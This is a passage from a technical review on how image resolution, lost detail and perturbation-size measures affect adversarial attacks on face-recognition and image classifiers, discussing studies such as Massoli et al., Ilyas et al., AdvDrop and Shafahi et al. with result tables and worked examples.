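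At 16 pixels, the targeted embedding attack almost never worked on the base network, even when Massoli and colleagues tried budgets from 8 to 64 and up to 1,000 steps. At 64 and 256 pixels, it worked better on the base network than on the cross-resolution network. Making the base network match a face to a particular person was therefore easier at higher resolution, the reverse of the trend in the classifier attacks.

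Massoli and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's inability to produce a useful embedding of a 16-pixel face, which they argue leaves the attacker no meaningful features to manipulate. Their earlier work offers some support. On IJB-B, a benchmark of people outside the training set, the base network ranked the right person first for 87.7% of full-resolution queries but only 3.2% of 16-pixel ones.

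But "meaningless" seems too strong for the faces in this experiment, since the base network matched 79.5% of them to the correct person out of 8,631 before any attack. It probably did much better here because it had trained on these people, and perhaps on these very photographs. Another possible reason for the failure is distance in embedding space, where Knoche and colleagues found that very blurred faces cluster far from sharp ones. An attacker would therefore have to move the embedding a long way to reach a particular sharp template. Under either explanation, weak features make it harder for an attacker to match a specific identity.

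The untargeted attack reached 100% success at 16 pixels. It is much easier than the targeted attack because it succeeds as soon as any wrong template is nearest, and for about a fifth of the faces, a wrong template was already nearest. Such success can have little practical effect. In the 2019 experiments, the untargeted attack changed the nearest template for 96.8% of faces, but the share of same-person pairs that the system rejected rose only from 4.1% to 9.9% at ε = 5. Massoli and colleagues point out that the search stopped once the nearest identity changed, so it didn't move the face further from the correct identity.

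### What happened in identification

Massoli and colleagues also passed the images from the classifier attacks to an identification system, which compared each image's embedding with the gallery of 8,631 templates. The hit rate is the percentage of images whose nearest template belongs to the expected person.

| Attack on the base network | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 64 pixels | 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
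| None | 79.5 | 95.3 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| JSMA, step 0.1 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 iterations | 7.6 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| EAD, penalty 0.1, 100 iterations | 17.5 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| EAD, penalty 1, 10 iterations | 44.8 | 38.0 | 26.7 | 25.5 |

Massoli and colleagues interpret a higher hit rate on attacked images as success for the attacker. This makes sense only if the expected person is now the false identity the classifier gave, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly. If a hit still meant the person in the photograph, a higher rate would mean that the attack had failed, and EAD would look weaker at low resolution instead of stronger.

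According to the paper, most of the classifier attacks failed to carry over, which agrees with the 2019 results. EAD carried over best, and more often at low resolution. Hit rates also avoid some of the saturation in the classification test. The 100-iteration EAD attack broke every face in that test, but its hit rate is 17.5% at 16 pixels and 6.2% at 256. JSMA had one of the steepest trends against the classifier, but its hit rate shows almost no trend.

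The hit rates probably cover only images that had already fooled the classifier, because the weakest JSMA setting has a hit rate of 12.2% on the 256-pixel faces but fooled the classifier on only 11.5% of them. If so, the attack succeeded at both stages on about 9% of the 16-pixel faces and 1% of the 256-pixel faces, and it would again be more successful at low resolution.

In a second identification test, half of the 100 people were not in the gallery and the system had to reject them. Massoli and colleagues set the acceptance threshold loosely enough to miss only 1% of the people in the gallery, then measured how many of the absent people the system wrongly accepted. Without an attack, the base network accepted 75.0% of them at 16 pixels and 1.0% at 256, so it was already close to useless on the blurriest faces. With classifier attacks, both networks accepted between 93.2% and 100% at every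 resolution, which is too close to the maximum to show a trend.

### What cross-resolution training changed

Cross-resolution training began with two copies of the base network, a teacher and a student. Massoli and colleagues froze the teacher's weights and showed it only full-resolution faces. The student saw the same faces, but the share of blurred ones rose steadily from none to all of them during training, with detail chosen at random from 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels. The student minimised

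classification loss + 0.1 × squared distance between the student's and teacher's embeddings

which rewarded it for giving a blurred face the embedding that the teacher gave the sharp original. On IJB-B, this raised the share of 16-pixel queries with the right person ranked first from 3.2% to 64.5%, while accuracy at full resolution fell from 87.7% to 84.4%.

In the attack study, Massoli and colleagues concluded that the retrained network's embeddings were much more robust than the base network's. At 16 pixels, however, the targeted embedding attack worked better on the retrained network. They don't count this against the retraining, since they think the base network resisted only because its features were useless. An operator might still care that retraining a network to recognise blurred faces also made those faces usable for impersonation.

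Neither network was clearly better at resisting attacks on its classification layer. The table gives attack success rates for the retrained network, with rates for the base network in brackets.

| Attack | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 64 pixels | 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, step 0.1 | 65.5 (76.1) | 62.8 (61.8) | 17.1 (25.5) | 6.9 (11.5) |
| Carlini–Wagner, 10 iterations | 86.4 (82.9) | 83.3 (72.9) | 52.8 (45.9) | 37.4 (32.7) |
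| EAD, penalty 1, 10 iterations | 72.6 (83.4) | 94.4 (85.1) | 86.9 (50.2) | 73.8 (27.9) |
| EAD, penalty 0.1, 10 iterations | 96.7 (95.7) | 99.6 (98.2) | 98.8 (94.5) | 98.5 (87.0) |

Retraining lowered the success rate of the weakest JSMA setting at three of the four resolutions but raised that of Carlini–Wagner at all four. The largest change was on sharp faces, where the success rate of EAD with a penalty of 1 and ten iterations rose from 27.9% to 73.8%. Against the retrained network, EAD no longer did better at low resolution overall. JSMA with a step of 0.5 succeeded on 97.0% of the retrained network's faces at 24 pixels, 100% at 64 and 69.6% at 256. This result also looks odd, and the paper does not explain the jump.

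Massoli and colleagues say the retrained network undeniably resists attacks much better in identification at every resolution. Their hit rates for the classifier attacks are more mixed. The retrained network has the lower rate in 26 of 36 comparisons, often by a wide margin for EAD, but the 100-iteration Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded more often against it than against the other network at 16, 24 and 256 pixels.

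### Faces from surveillance cameras

Artificially blurred photographs only approximate distant faces, so Massoli and colleagues repeated the classification attacks on SCface, a set of about 4,000 indoor pictures of 130 people. Five surveillance cameras photographed each person from 4.2, 2.6 and 1.0 metres, and the most distant faces have the least detail. These are the success rates for three settings that did not saturate.

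| Attack and network | 4.2 m | 2.6 m | 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, step 0.1, base | 97.2 | 94.6 | 64.7 |
| JSMA, step 0.1, retrained | 33.3 | 25.9 | 18.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 10 iterations, base | 94.4 | 98.8 | 88.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 10 iterations, retrained | 80.6 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| EAD, penalty 1, 10 iterations, base | 88.9 | 90.4 | 65.1 |
| EAD, penalty 1, 10 iterations, retrained | 30.6 | 37.9 | 21.6 |

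In all six rows, the attack did worst on the closest faces. The trend is less clear between 4.2 and 2.6 metres, and four of the rows peak at 2.6 metres. The success rates at 4.2 metres may be based on only about 36 images, because every rate the paper gives for that distance is a multiple of 1/36 after rounding. One image would then change the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, enough to explain much of the irregularity but not JSMA's fall from 97.2% to 64.7%.

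These results support the trend beyond artificially blurred images, but they isolate the effect of detail less well, because the cameras varied in quality and distance can change the lighting and the angle of the face as well as its size in pixels. The paper also doesn't explain how networks trained to classify the people in VGGFace2 classified the people in SCface.

Cross-resolution training helped much more consistently here. It cut the success of EAD with a penalty of 1 and ten iterations from 65.1% to 21.6% on the closest faces. On sharp VGGFace2 faces, retraining had made the same attack far more successful. This reversal, which Massoli and colleagues don't discuss, makes it hard to accept any general claim about the benefits of the training. With more than 50 steps, PGD approached 100% success on SCface in every case, and the retrained network was only slightly more resistant.

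### Lost information as the cause

Massoli and colleagues say they somewhat expected the trend. They interpret it as a result of lost facial information, but did not test that explanation separately.

The retrained network helps rule out the possibility that blurred faces were easy targets only because the base network had never learned to recognise them. Retraining raised the hit rate on unattacked 16-pixel faces from 79.5% to 96.7%, close to the 99.7% for sharp ones. If unfamiliarity had caused most of the trend, attack success on blurred faces should then have dropped towards the level for sharp faces. But the ten-iteration Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded on 86.4% of faces at 16 pixels and 37.4% at 256, and the weakest JSMA setting on 65.5% and 6.9%. The gap largely closed for EAD, but mainly because sharp faces became easier to attack. Ordinary recognition errors are also unlikely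 to have produced the trend, because the retrained network made so few of them.

Lost information is therefore a reasonable explanation, but not the only one. The networks may also be more sensitive to changes in a smooth, enlarged image than in a sharp one. Massoli and colleagues had full access to both networks and could have measured margins and gradients at each resolution, but they report neither. The targeted embedding attack on the base network also shows that poor features can hinder the attacker, so lost information cannot explain the results for every attack goal.

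No later study appears to have repeated the experiment. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues changed input size along with detail. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) did the same, using faces at 32, 64 and 128 pixels, and judged attacks by whether they also evaded a detector. The evidence that low-resolution faces are easier to attack at a fixed input size therefore comes largely from two networks of the same design, tested by the group that developed the cross-resolution training.

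## Whether the lost detail was making the model robust or fragile

A feature can differ reliably between classes and still be easy for an attacker to change. If blurring removes mostly features of this kind, the model could make more ordinary mistakes but become harder to attack. The usual explanation, that an image with fewer discriminative features should be easier to attack, relies on the assumption that those features protect the model.

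### Predictive features that fail under attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define the distinction formally. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful for some ρ > 0 if

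E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over images. It is γ-robustly useful for some γ > 0 if

E[lowest value of y · f(x + δ) that an allowed perturbation δ can produce] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the class on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, robust or not.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by building a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. They started from unrelated images and adjusted each one until that network computed nearly the same features from it as from an original training image. A new network given only ordinary training on these altered images was fairly accurate on the normal test set and also resisted attacks. The altered images kept only some of the information in the originals, so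 in this case losing information made a network more robust.

They also tested whether a network can learn from fragile features alone. They perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then used that class as the label. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the originals. In a harder version, the new label depended on the true class, so relying on the robust features would consistently give the wrong answer. A network trained on that version still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

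Blur doesn't necessarily remove the fragile features and leave the robust ones, since Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to choose what to keep. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, blur may remove both together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. Some attacks may not use predictive features at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights, and removing detail from the image wouldn't necessarily fix those.

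### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier takes two measurements from each image, one of coarse shape and one of fine texture. The coarse measurement averages +2 for one class and −2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine measurement averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both have bell-shaped noise, and the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other. The two measurements predict the class equally well, and each has a usefulness of 0.89 on Ilyas and colleagues' scale.

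If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.4, the coarse measurement's usefulness falls to 0.72 and the fine measurement's falls to −0.89. The fine measurement then predicts the wrong class as reliably as it used to predict the right one.

The most accurate linear rule weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance:

score = 2 × coarse + 20 × fine

The average score is 8 in the correct direction, and the attacker can move it by 0.4 × (2 + 20) = 8.8.

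| Invented case | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both measurements available | 99.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine detail lost, and the rule ignores it | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| Fine detail lost, but the rule is unchanged | 97.7% | 0.8% |

If the rule ignores the fine measurement, the average margin falls from 8 to 4, but the dual norm of the gradient falls from 22 to 2. The estimated minimum distortion for an average image therefore rises from 0.36 to 2. In this case, losing detail lowers clean accuracy and raises robustness.

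If the classifier's rule is unchanged, it still responds to fine texture even though the image no longer contains any. An attacker can therefore add false texture with no real texture to counteract it. The margin halves while the gradient stays the same, so the estimated minimum distortion falls to 0.18.

The result also depends on the detail being fragile. If the second measurement had averaged ±2 with a standard deviation of 1, like the first, dropping it from the rule would have lowered robust accuracy from 98.8% to 94.5%.

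Massoli and colleagues' experiment resembles the unchanged rule, because their base network was trained on ordinary photographs and the attacker could probably add fine patterns to the blurred faces. Cross-resolution training wouldn't necessarily have changed this, because the network was also retrained on sharp faces, where fine detail was still useful. This could explain why blurred faces stayed easier to attack with most methods after retraining. A network with a small input is closer to the rule that ignores fine detail, since the input has no pixels where an attacker could add such detail.

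### Attacking and removing frequency bands

Researchers can separate real images into frequency bands, even though the images don't divide neatly into coarse and fine measurements. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, using ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. An image of that size can hold up to 112 light-and-dark cycles along a row and about 158 along a diagonal. The researchers tested several families of convolutional networks and transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches.

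Their attack is a version of PGD that filters the gradient at every step to keep only the chosen frequencies. Taking the sign of the filtered gradient spreads some of the change into other frequencies, so they also ran the attack without taking the sign.

Attacks on MobileNetV3-Large, a convolutional network, left its low-frequency features fairly stable whichever frequencies they used. Attacks at both low and high frequencies degraded its high-frequency features. The networks could still classify some attacked photographs correctly from the low frequencies alone, but misclassified them once the high frequencies were included. High frequencies can also outweigh low ones without an attack. Networks assigned low-frequency pictures of several similar classes of spider to one class, then moved towards the correct classes as finer detail returned.

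This might suggest that a network restricted to low frequencies would be robust. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training MobileNetV1, another convolutional network, from scratch on filtered photographs. The table shows the percentage classified correctly. The comparable widths are approximate and assume two pixels per cycle.

| Frequencies kept | Comparable image width | Ordinary network, no attack | Retrained network, no attack | Retrained, attack at kept frequencies | Retrained, attack at removed frequencies |
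|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–105 | 210 pixels | 72.8 | 72.9 | 0.2 | 9.6 |
| 0–45 | 90 pixels | 53.1 | 70.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0–25 | 50 pixels | 29.3 | 66.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0–10 | 20 pixels | 4.6 | 52.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy but gave almost no protection against attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on low frequencies alone makes a network less robust. When the attack used only frequencies from 0 to 10, the ordinary network still classified 31.1% of images correctly and the retrained one only 0.5%. But the comparison is uneven, because the attack could alter all the frequencies the retrained network used, while the ordinary network could also use higher ones. Against attacks across nearly the whole spectrum, the ordinary network scored only 0.1%, which is too low for a further drop to be measured.

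In the last column, an attack made of patterns finer than frequency 45 cut accuracy from 70.6% to 0.8% in a network trained only on frequencies up to 45. Training on blurred images evidently doesn't teach a network to ignore fine detail. A likely reason is that the training images contain no fine patterns, so training never penalizes the network for responding to them.

A more recent experiment by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, supports this. They began with networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. The more robust networks relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.87) and less on those from 56 to 112 (−0.81). To test whether this reliance caused the robustness, they trained new ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes, with five runs per condition.

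In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the waves outside a chosen band but kept their strength. The fine patterns remained but no longer helped identify the class. They ran ℓ∞ PGD on unmodified test images, with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 7/255. Networks steered towards low frequencies were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so, even though their reliance on low frequencies had shifted much further than in the brain-guided networks. Steering networks towards frequencies around 28 to 56 made them markedly less robust, although reliance on that band had the strongest correlation with robustness among the brain-guided networks, at 0.98.

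Training on filtered images instead of scrambled ones didn't improve robustness. The difference may arise because scrambled patterns cause errors in a network that relies on them, whereas filtered images do nothing to reduce its response to such patterns. Shao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

In other tasks, removing detail can have the effect that Ilyas and colleagues' distinction predicts. *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) examines detectors of computer-generated or altered images. These detectors tend to rely on faint high-frequency traces. When trained and tested on only low frequencies, two of them became less accurate on their own dataset but significantly more robust, and they worked better on other datasets. Those traces may be unusually fragile, so the result may not apply to faces or ordinary objects.

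Whether fine detail is the fragile part depends on how the network was trained. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that the middle and high frequencies of attacked images cause most of the damage to ordinary networks, while the low and middle frequencies cause most of the damage to adversarially trained ones. Blurring mainly removes high frequencies, so it would remove less of what makes an adversarially trained network vulnerable.

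Coping with missing detail is also a different ability from resisting an attack. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a network trained to rely more on edges resisted small FGSM and PGD attacks better than the baseline but did worse on heavily pixelated images. The paper doesn't test larger budgets or stronger combinations of attacks. In *Frequency Regularization* (2025), a penalty on large weights shifted a network towards low frequencies, which helped on low-resolution images but made accuracy fall faster as random noise increased.

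### Causing errors by removing detail

An attacker can also fool a network by removing detail. *AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) divides an image into 8 × 8 blocks, converts each block into frequency components, and rounds every component to a multiple of some step size. JPEG compression discards detail in a similar way, but with step sizes designed around human vision. AdvDrop uses gradients to find step sizes that make the network fail. Ordinary rounding gives no useful gradient, so the attack starts with a smooth approximation and gradually sharpens it.

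Duan and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 using 2,000 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. When each step size could grow by up to 20, untargeted attacks succeeded on 98.55% of them and targeted attacks on 97.20%. With a limit of 100, the rates rose to 100% and 99.95%, and the image files shrank by 36% on average. The attack removed more high-frequency than low-frequency information and often concentrated on richly textured areas, such as a penguin's feathers.

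These results show that a network can depend on detail that people barely notice. But removing detail indiscriminately did far less harm. When Duan and colleagues discarded the high frequencies without optimising what to remove, the network still classified 86.5% of the photographs correctly. When they replaced the smooth approximation in their attack with ordinary rounding, the attack's success rate fell from 97.20% to 5.00%. The attack works mainly because it optimises which detail to remove, which a blurry camera does not do.

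AdvDrop's rounding can strengthen a pattern as well as erase it. For example, a component of 60 becomes 100 if the step size is 100. The attacker also knows the correct class when choosing the step sizes, and so can choose ones that push the model towards a wrong answer.

An adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified 44.5% of the same attacked images. Its error rates on images from six other attacks on the standard network were similar, between 41.6% and 43.0%, so the result is weak evidence that the adversarially trained network also depends on fragile detail. Most of these errors were probably mistakes it would also make on the unaltered photographs, since Duan and colleagues had selected the photographs because the standard network classified them correctly.

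AdvDrop attacks sharp images by removing detail, so it doesn't test whether images that have already lost detail are easier to attack. Testing that would require blurring the images first and then measuring how large a further change is needed to make the model misclassify them.

### What super-resolution can test

If missing detail makes blurred images easy to attack, restoring it should make them harder to attack. Super-resolution can test this only indirectly, because it guesses the missing detail and adds no information about the class. A real gain in robustness would suggest that the classifier had trouble with the form of the blurred image, and that lost information was not the main cause. If robustness did not improve, lost information could be the cause, but the perturbation might also have survived the restoration.

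Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, reduced noise in attacked images and then enlarged them with a super-resolution network called EDSR. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that each classifier had identified correctly before the attack. These are the results for Inception v3, a convolutional network, with JPEG compression for comparison.

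| Attack | Correct without defence | With JPEG compression | With noise reduction and super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 30.5% | 48.8% | 79.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.8% | 80.5% | 96.0% |
| MDI²FGSM | 0.6% | 1.3% | 31.7% |

MDI²FGSM is a multi-step version of FGSM that randomly resizes and pads the image during the search, so its perturbations survive such changes better. Super-resolution helped least against this attack.

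Mustafa and colleagues argue that super-resolution moves attacked images back towards the range of natural images. Their experiment gives little reason to think that missing detail caused the vulnerability. The photographs weren't short of detail before the attack, and JPEG compression, which removes detail, also restored the correct classification of most images attacked with Carlini–Wagner. Both defences may work by disturbing a finely tuned perturbation. The attacker also computed each perturbation without knowing about the defence. An attacker who did know could target the super-resolution network too, and *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found such networks, including EDSR, highly vulnerable.

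A privacy study suggests the opposite. *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free* (Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues, 2022) considers people who share only small photographs and want to prevent automatic recognition. Someone else may enlarge the photographs with super-resolution and classify them, so the owners add adversarial perturbations before sharing.

Rajabi and colleagues trained a small network on 56 × 56 images from ten ImageNet classes and used it to compute one-step perturbations. A super-resolution network called CAR then enlarged the perturbed images fourfold in each direction for a much larger classifier. They tested 300 images that this classifier identified correctly when enlarged without a perturbation. The perturbations fooled it on 95.8% of these images at ε = 0.03 and 88.8% at ε = 0.01, even though they were computed without access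 to CAR or the classifier.

Super-resolution made the perturbations larger. At ε = 0.03, the MSE between the clean and attacked images was about 7.5 times as high after enlargement as before. The high success rate may therefore come from this amplification as much as from any weakness of low-resolution images. Rajabi and colleagues don't report how often the same perturbations succeed after ordinary interpolation, which would help to separate the two.

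They also report that perturbed images fooled an adversarially trained network more than 71.5% of the time, but the test favored the attacker. The network had trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size 3, while the attack allowed perturbations of up to 6. The attacker also had full access to the classifier, though not to the super-resolution network. In this test, the attacker perturbed full-sized images, which Rajabi and colleagues then shrank and restored.

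| ℓ2 budget | Full-sized attacked images | Shrunk and restored ×2 | Shrunk and restored ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.5% | 31.4% | 27.6% |
| 6 | 71.5% | 71.6% | 63.6% |

Restoring an image after a fourfold reduction lowered the attack success rate somewhat at both budgets, but the reduction may have removed part of the perturbation. When Rajabi and colleagues tried the same images on a second adversarially trained network, shrinking and restoring them raised the success rate instead, from 12.1% to 22.3% at a budget of 3 and a fourfold reduction.

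The selection effect further complicates the results, because Rajabi and colleagues attacked only images that were still classified correctly after restoration. An ordinary ResNet-101 recognised 86% of the ImageNet photographs it had classified correctly at full size after CAR restored them from a twofold reduction, but only 39% after a fourfold one. Both studies also added the perturbation before super-resolution, so their results depend on how the restoration network affects the perturbation as well as on how vulnerable the restored image is. Neither study compares a blurred image with its restored version when the attacker can alter the classifier's input directly.

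## How the measure of perturbation size changes the comparison

Massoli and colleagues could give every face the same perturbation budget because every copy had 150,528 input values. When input size varies, attacks with the same measured size can be very different. Shifting every value by 0.01, as in the earlier example, produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of about 1.1 in a 64 × 64 colour image and about 4.4 in a 256 × 256 one, although its ℓ∞ size and MSE are the same in both.

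Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give a general rule. To keep the typical change per value constant, a budget in the ℓp norm has to grow with the number of values:

εₚ = ε∞ × n^(1/p)

To allow the same typical change per value at every resolution, an ℓ2 budget has to grow with √n, where n is the number of values in the image, and so in proportion to the image's width. With a fixed ℓ2 budget of 2, an attacker can change a typical value by 1.8% of its range at 64 × 64 but only 0.45% at 256 × 256.

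### Extra pixels that add no detail

The effect of the measure is easiest to see when nothing else changes. Take a small image x with n values and a classifier f. Copy each pixel into a b × b block of identical pixels to make a large image U(x) with b²n values. Then build a classifier F for large images that averages each block, which produces a small image again, and passes the result to f:

F(z) = f(A(z))

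where A is the averaging step. Averaging identical copies returns the original pixel, so A(U(x)) = x and F gives every unattacked image the same answer as f. The detail, the features and the clean accuracy are all the same.

Let r₂ and r∞ be the smallest ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distortions of x that fool f. The smallest distortions of U(x) that fool F are exactly b × r₂ in ℓ2 and r∞ in ℓ∞.

If a perturbation δ fools the classifier f on a small image x, the attacker can enlarge δ the same way as the image, with a function U that copies each pixel into a b × b block. Averaging each block turns U(x) + U(δ) back into x + δ, which fools f. Each squared change appears b² times in U(δ), so U(δ) has b times the ℓ2 size of δ, while its largest single change is the same. The smallest perturbation that succeeds on the enlarged image therefore can't be larger than U(δ) by either measure.

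They can't be smaller either. If a perturbation η fools F, its block averages must fool f, so those averages have an ℓ2 size of at least r₂ and an ℓ∞ size of at least r∞. Within one block, let the changes be η₁, η₂ and so on, with mean η̄. Then

sum of ηᵢ² = b²η̄² + sum of (ηᵢ − η̄)² ≥ b²η̄²

Adding this up over all the blocks shows that the ℓ2 size of η is at least b × r₂. The largest change in a block is also at least as large as the block's average change, so the ℓ∞ size of η is at least r∞. For the MSE, the factor of b cancels:

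(b × r₂)² / (b²n) = r₂² / n

Comparing the margin with the gradient leads to the same conclusion. Replacing each pixel with b² copies leaves the margin unchanged and divides the pixel's gradient equally among the copies. The length of the gradient, which matters for ℓ2 attacks, therefore falls by a factor of b, but the sum of its absolute values, which matters for ℓ∞ attacks, stays the same.

Suppose that a 28 × 28 digit has a minimum ℓ2 distortion of 1.5 and a minimum ℓ∞ distortion of 0.1. Enlarging it with b = 4 gives a 112 × 112 digit with a minimum ℓ2 distortion of 6. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, an attack can succeed on the small digit but not on the large one. Yet if the attacker enlarges the successful small perturbation by copying each of its pixels into a 4 × 4 block, the two attacked digits look identical when displayed at the same size.

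A single pixel shows where the factor of four comes from. Darkening one pixel of the small digit by 0.2 has an ℓ2 size of 0.2. To have the same effect on the large digit, the attacker can darken all 16 copies of that pixel by 0.2, which has an ℓ2 size of √(16 × 0.04) = 0.8. Darkening only four of the copies by 0.8 gives the same block average but doubles the ℓ2 size to 1.6.

MSE gives the right comparison when an image is enlarged by copying pixels, but not when it is enlarged by adding a border that the classifier ignores. Suppose a grey border enlarges the small digit's image to 112 × 112. The attacker needs the same perturbation as before, so its ℓ2 size is still 1.5, but its MSE falls to a sixteenth because the same total squared error is averaged over 16 times as many values.

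| Invented digit | Input values | Minimum ℓ2 | Minimum ℓ∞ | Minimum MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 28 × 28 | 784 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.0029 |
| Copied pixels, 112 × 112 | 12,544 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.0029 |
| Grey border, 112 × 112 | 12,544 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.00018 |

With a fixed ℓ2 budget, the original looks easier to attack than the copied version, while with a fixed MSE budget it looks harder to attack than the bordered one. All three look equally easy to attack only with a fixed ℓ∞ budget, and only if the classifiers ignore any new patterns the extra pixels make possible. An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, so an attacker with 16 times as many values can make 16 times the total squared change, and many networks respond to some of the extra change.

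### Networks trained on enlarged images

A network trained on copied pixels can learn to average each block, but ordinary training doesn't force it to. The pixel-copied MNIST digits that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe come from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). In that paper, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues trained networks on digits at 28 × 28, 56 × 56 and 112 × 112 pixels, changing only the fully connected layer to fit the larger inputs, and measured perturbations in ℓ2.

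After ordinary training, the networks for enlarged digits were far easier to fool than the one for the originals. The use of ℓ2 can't explain this, since it should make enlarged digits look harder to fool. A block-averaging classifier would need an ℓ2 perturbation four times as large at 112 × 112 as at 28 × 28. At equal ℓ2 size, a perturbation of the largest digits also has only a sixteenth of the MSE of one at the original size.

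Shafahi and colleagues prove that this weakness doesn't come from the enlarged digits themselves. Block averaging turns any classifier for small digits into one for large digits that withstands ℓ2 perturbations b times as big. Conversely, copying pixels lets a classifier for large digits work on small ones. The copying turns a perturbation of size ε into one of size bε, so if the large-digit classifier withstands bε, the combination withstands ε. The limit on what any classifier can withstand is therefore exactly b times as high for the enlarged digits in ℓ2, and equal for both sizes in MSE.

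After adversarial training, the networks matched this result. When Shafahi and colleagues plotted the share of digits misclassified under attack against the ℓ2 budget, the curve doubled in width from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56, and again from 56 × 56 to 112 × 112. They conclude that the extra fragility after ordinary training came from a weakness in the training, and they suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to the limit. The doubling is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't establish it, because three networks that all fell short of their limits by the same proportion would produce the same pattern.

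Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a similar experiment with an ℓ∞ budget, for which block averaging predicts no effect of size. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, then trained convolutional networks with almost the same structure and the same number of weights at each size. With ordinary training, clean accuracy didn't depend on size, but vulnerability rose with it. Stronger adversarial training weakened this link until it disappeared, although clean accuracy began to fall at about that point. The attack budget was only 0.08% of the pixel range, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for larger budgets.

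Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, enlarged MNIST digits by adding grey borders, which leave the ℓ2 distance between any two images unchanged. Their ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool in ℓ2 as the border grew, until the effect levelled off. They also prove for a simple two-layer network that the ℓ2 size sufficient for one kind of attack levels off as the input grows, while the sufficient ℓ∞ size falls towards zero, because spreading a fixed ℓ2 perturbation over more values makes each change smaller. Judged by ℓ∞ alone, the network would seem to become more fragile without limit.

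These experiments separate the effect of measurement from a real change in the network, but they provide little evidence about photographs taken at higher resolution, whose extra pixels carry new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the MNIST findings inconclusive because the setting is so simple. Image content can also matter more than input size. Shafahi and colleagues compared the 56 × 56 digits, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. A given ℓ2 budget is almost equivalent for both, but the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs.

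### Changing the resolution of a robust network's input

Many networks accept images larger than those they trained on, so researchers can vary resolution without changing the weights. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) tested eight adversarially trained networks, which were among the most robust ImageNet models of the time, on images from 192 to 384 pixels per side. All eight had trained on 224 × 224 images against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 4/255. They received no further training, and the only adjustment was to how the transformers represent the position of each patch.

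Every network was most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, above its training resolution. Using the better of these two sizes raised each network's robust accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points. The most robust network, a version of the large convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, reached 76.9% clean accuracy and 57.3% robust accuracy at 256 pixels. The table gives its accuracy at several budgets under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

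| ℓ∞ budget | 192 pixels | 224 pixels (training size) | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

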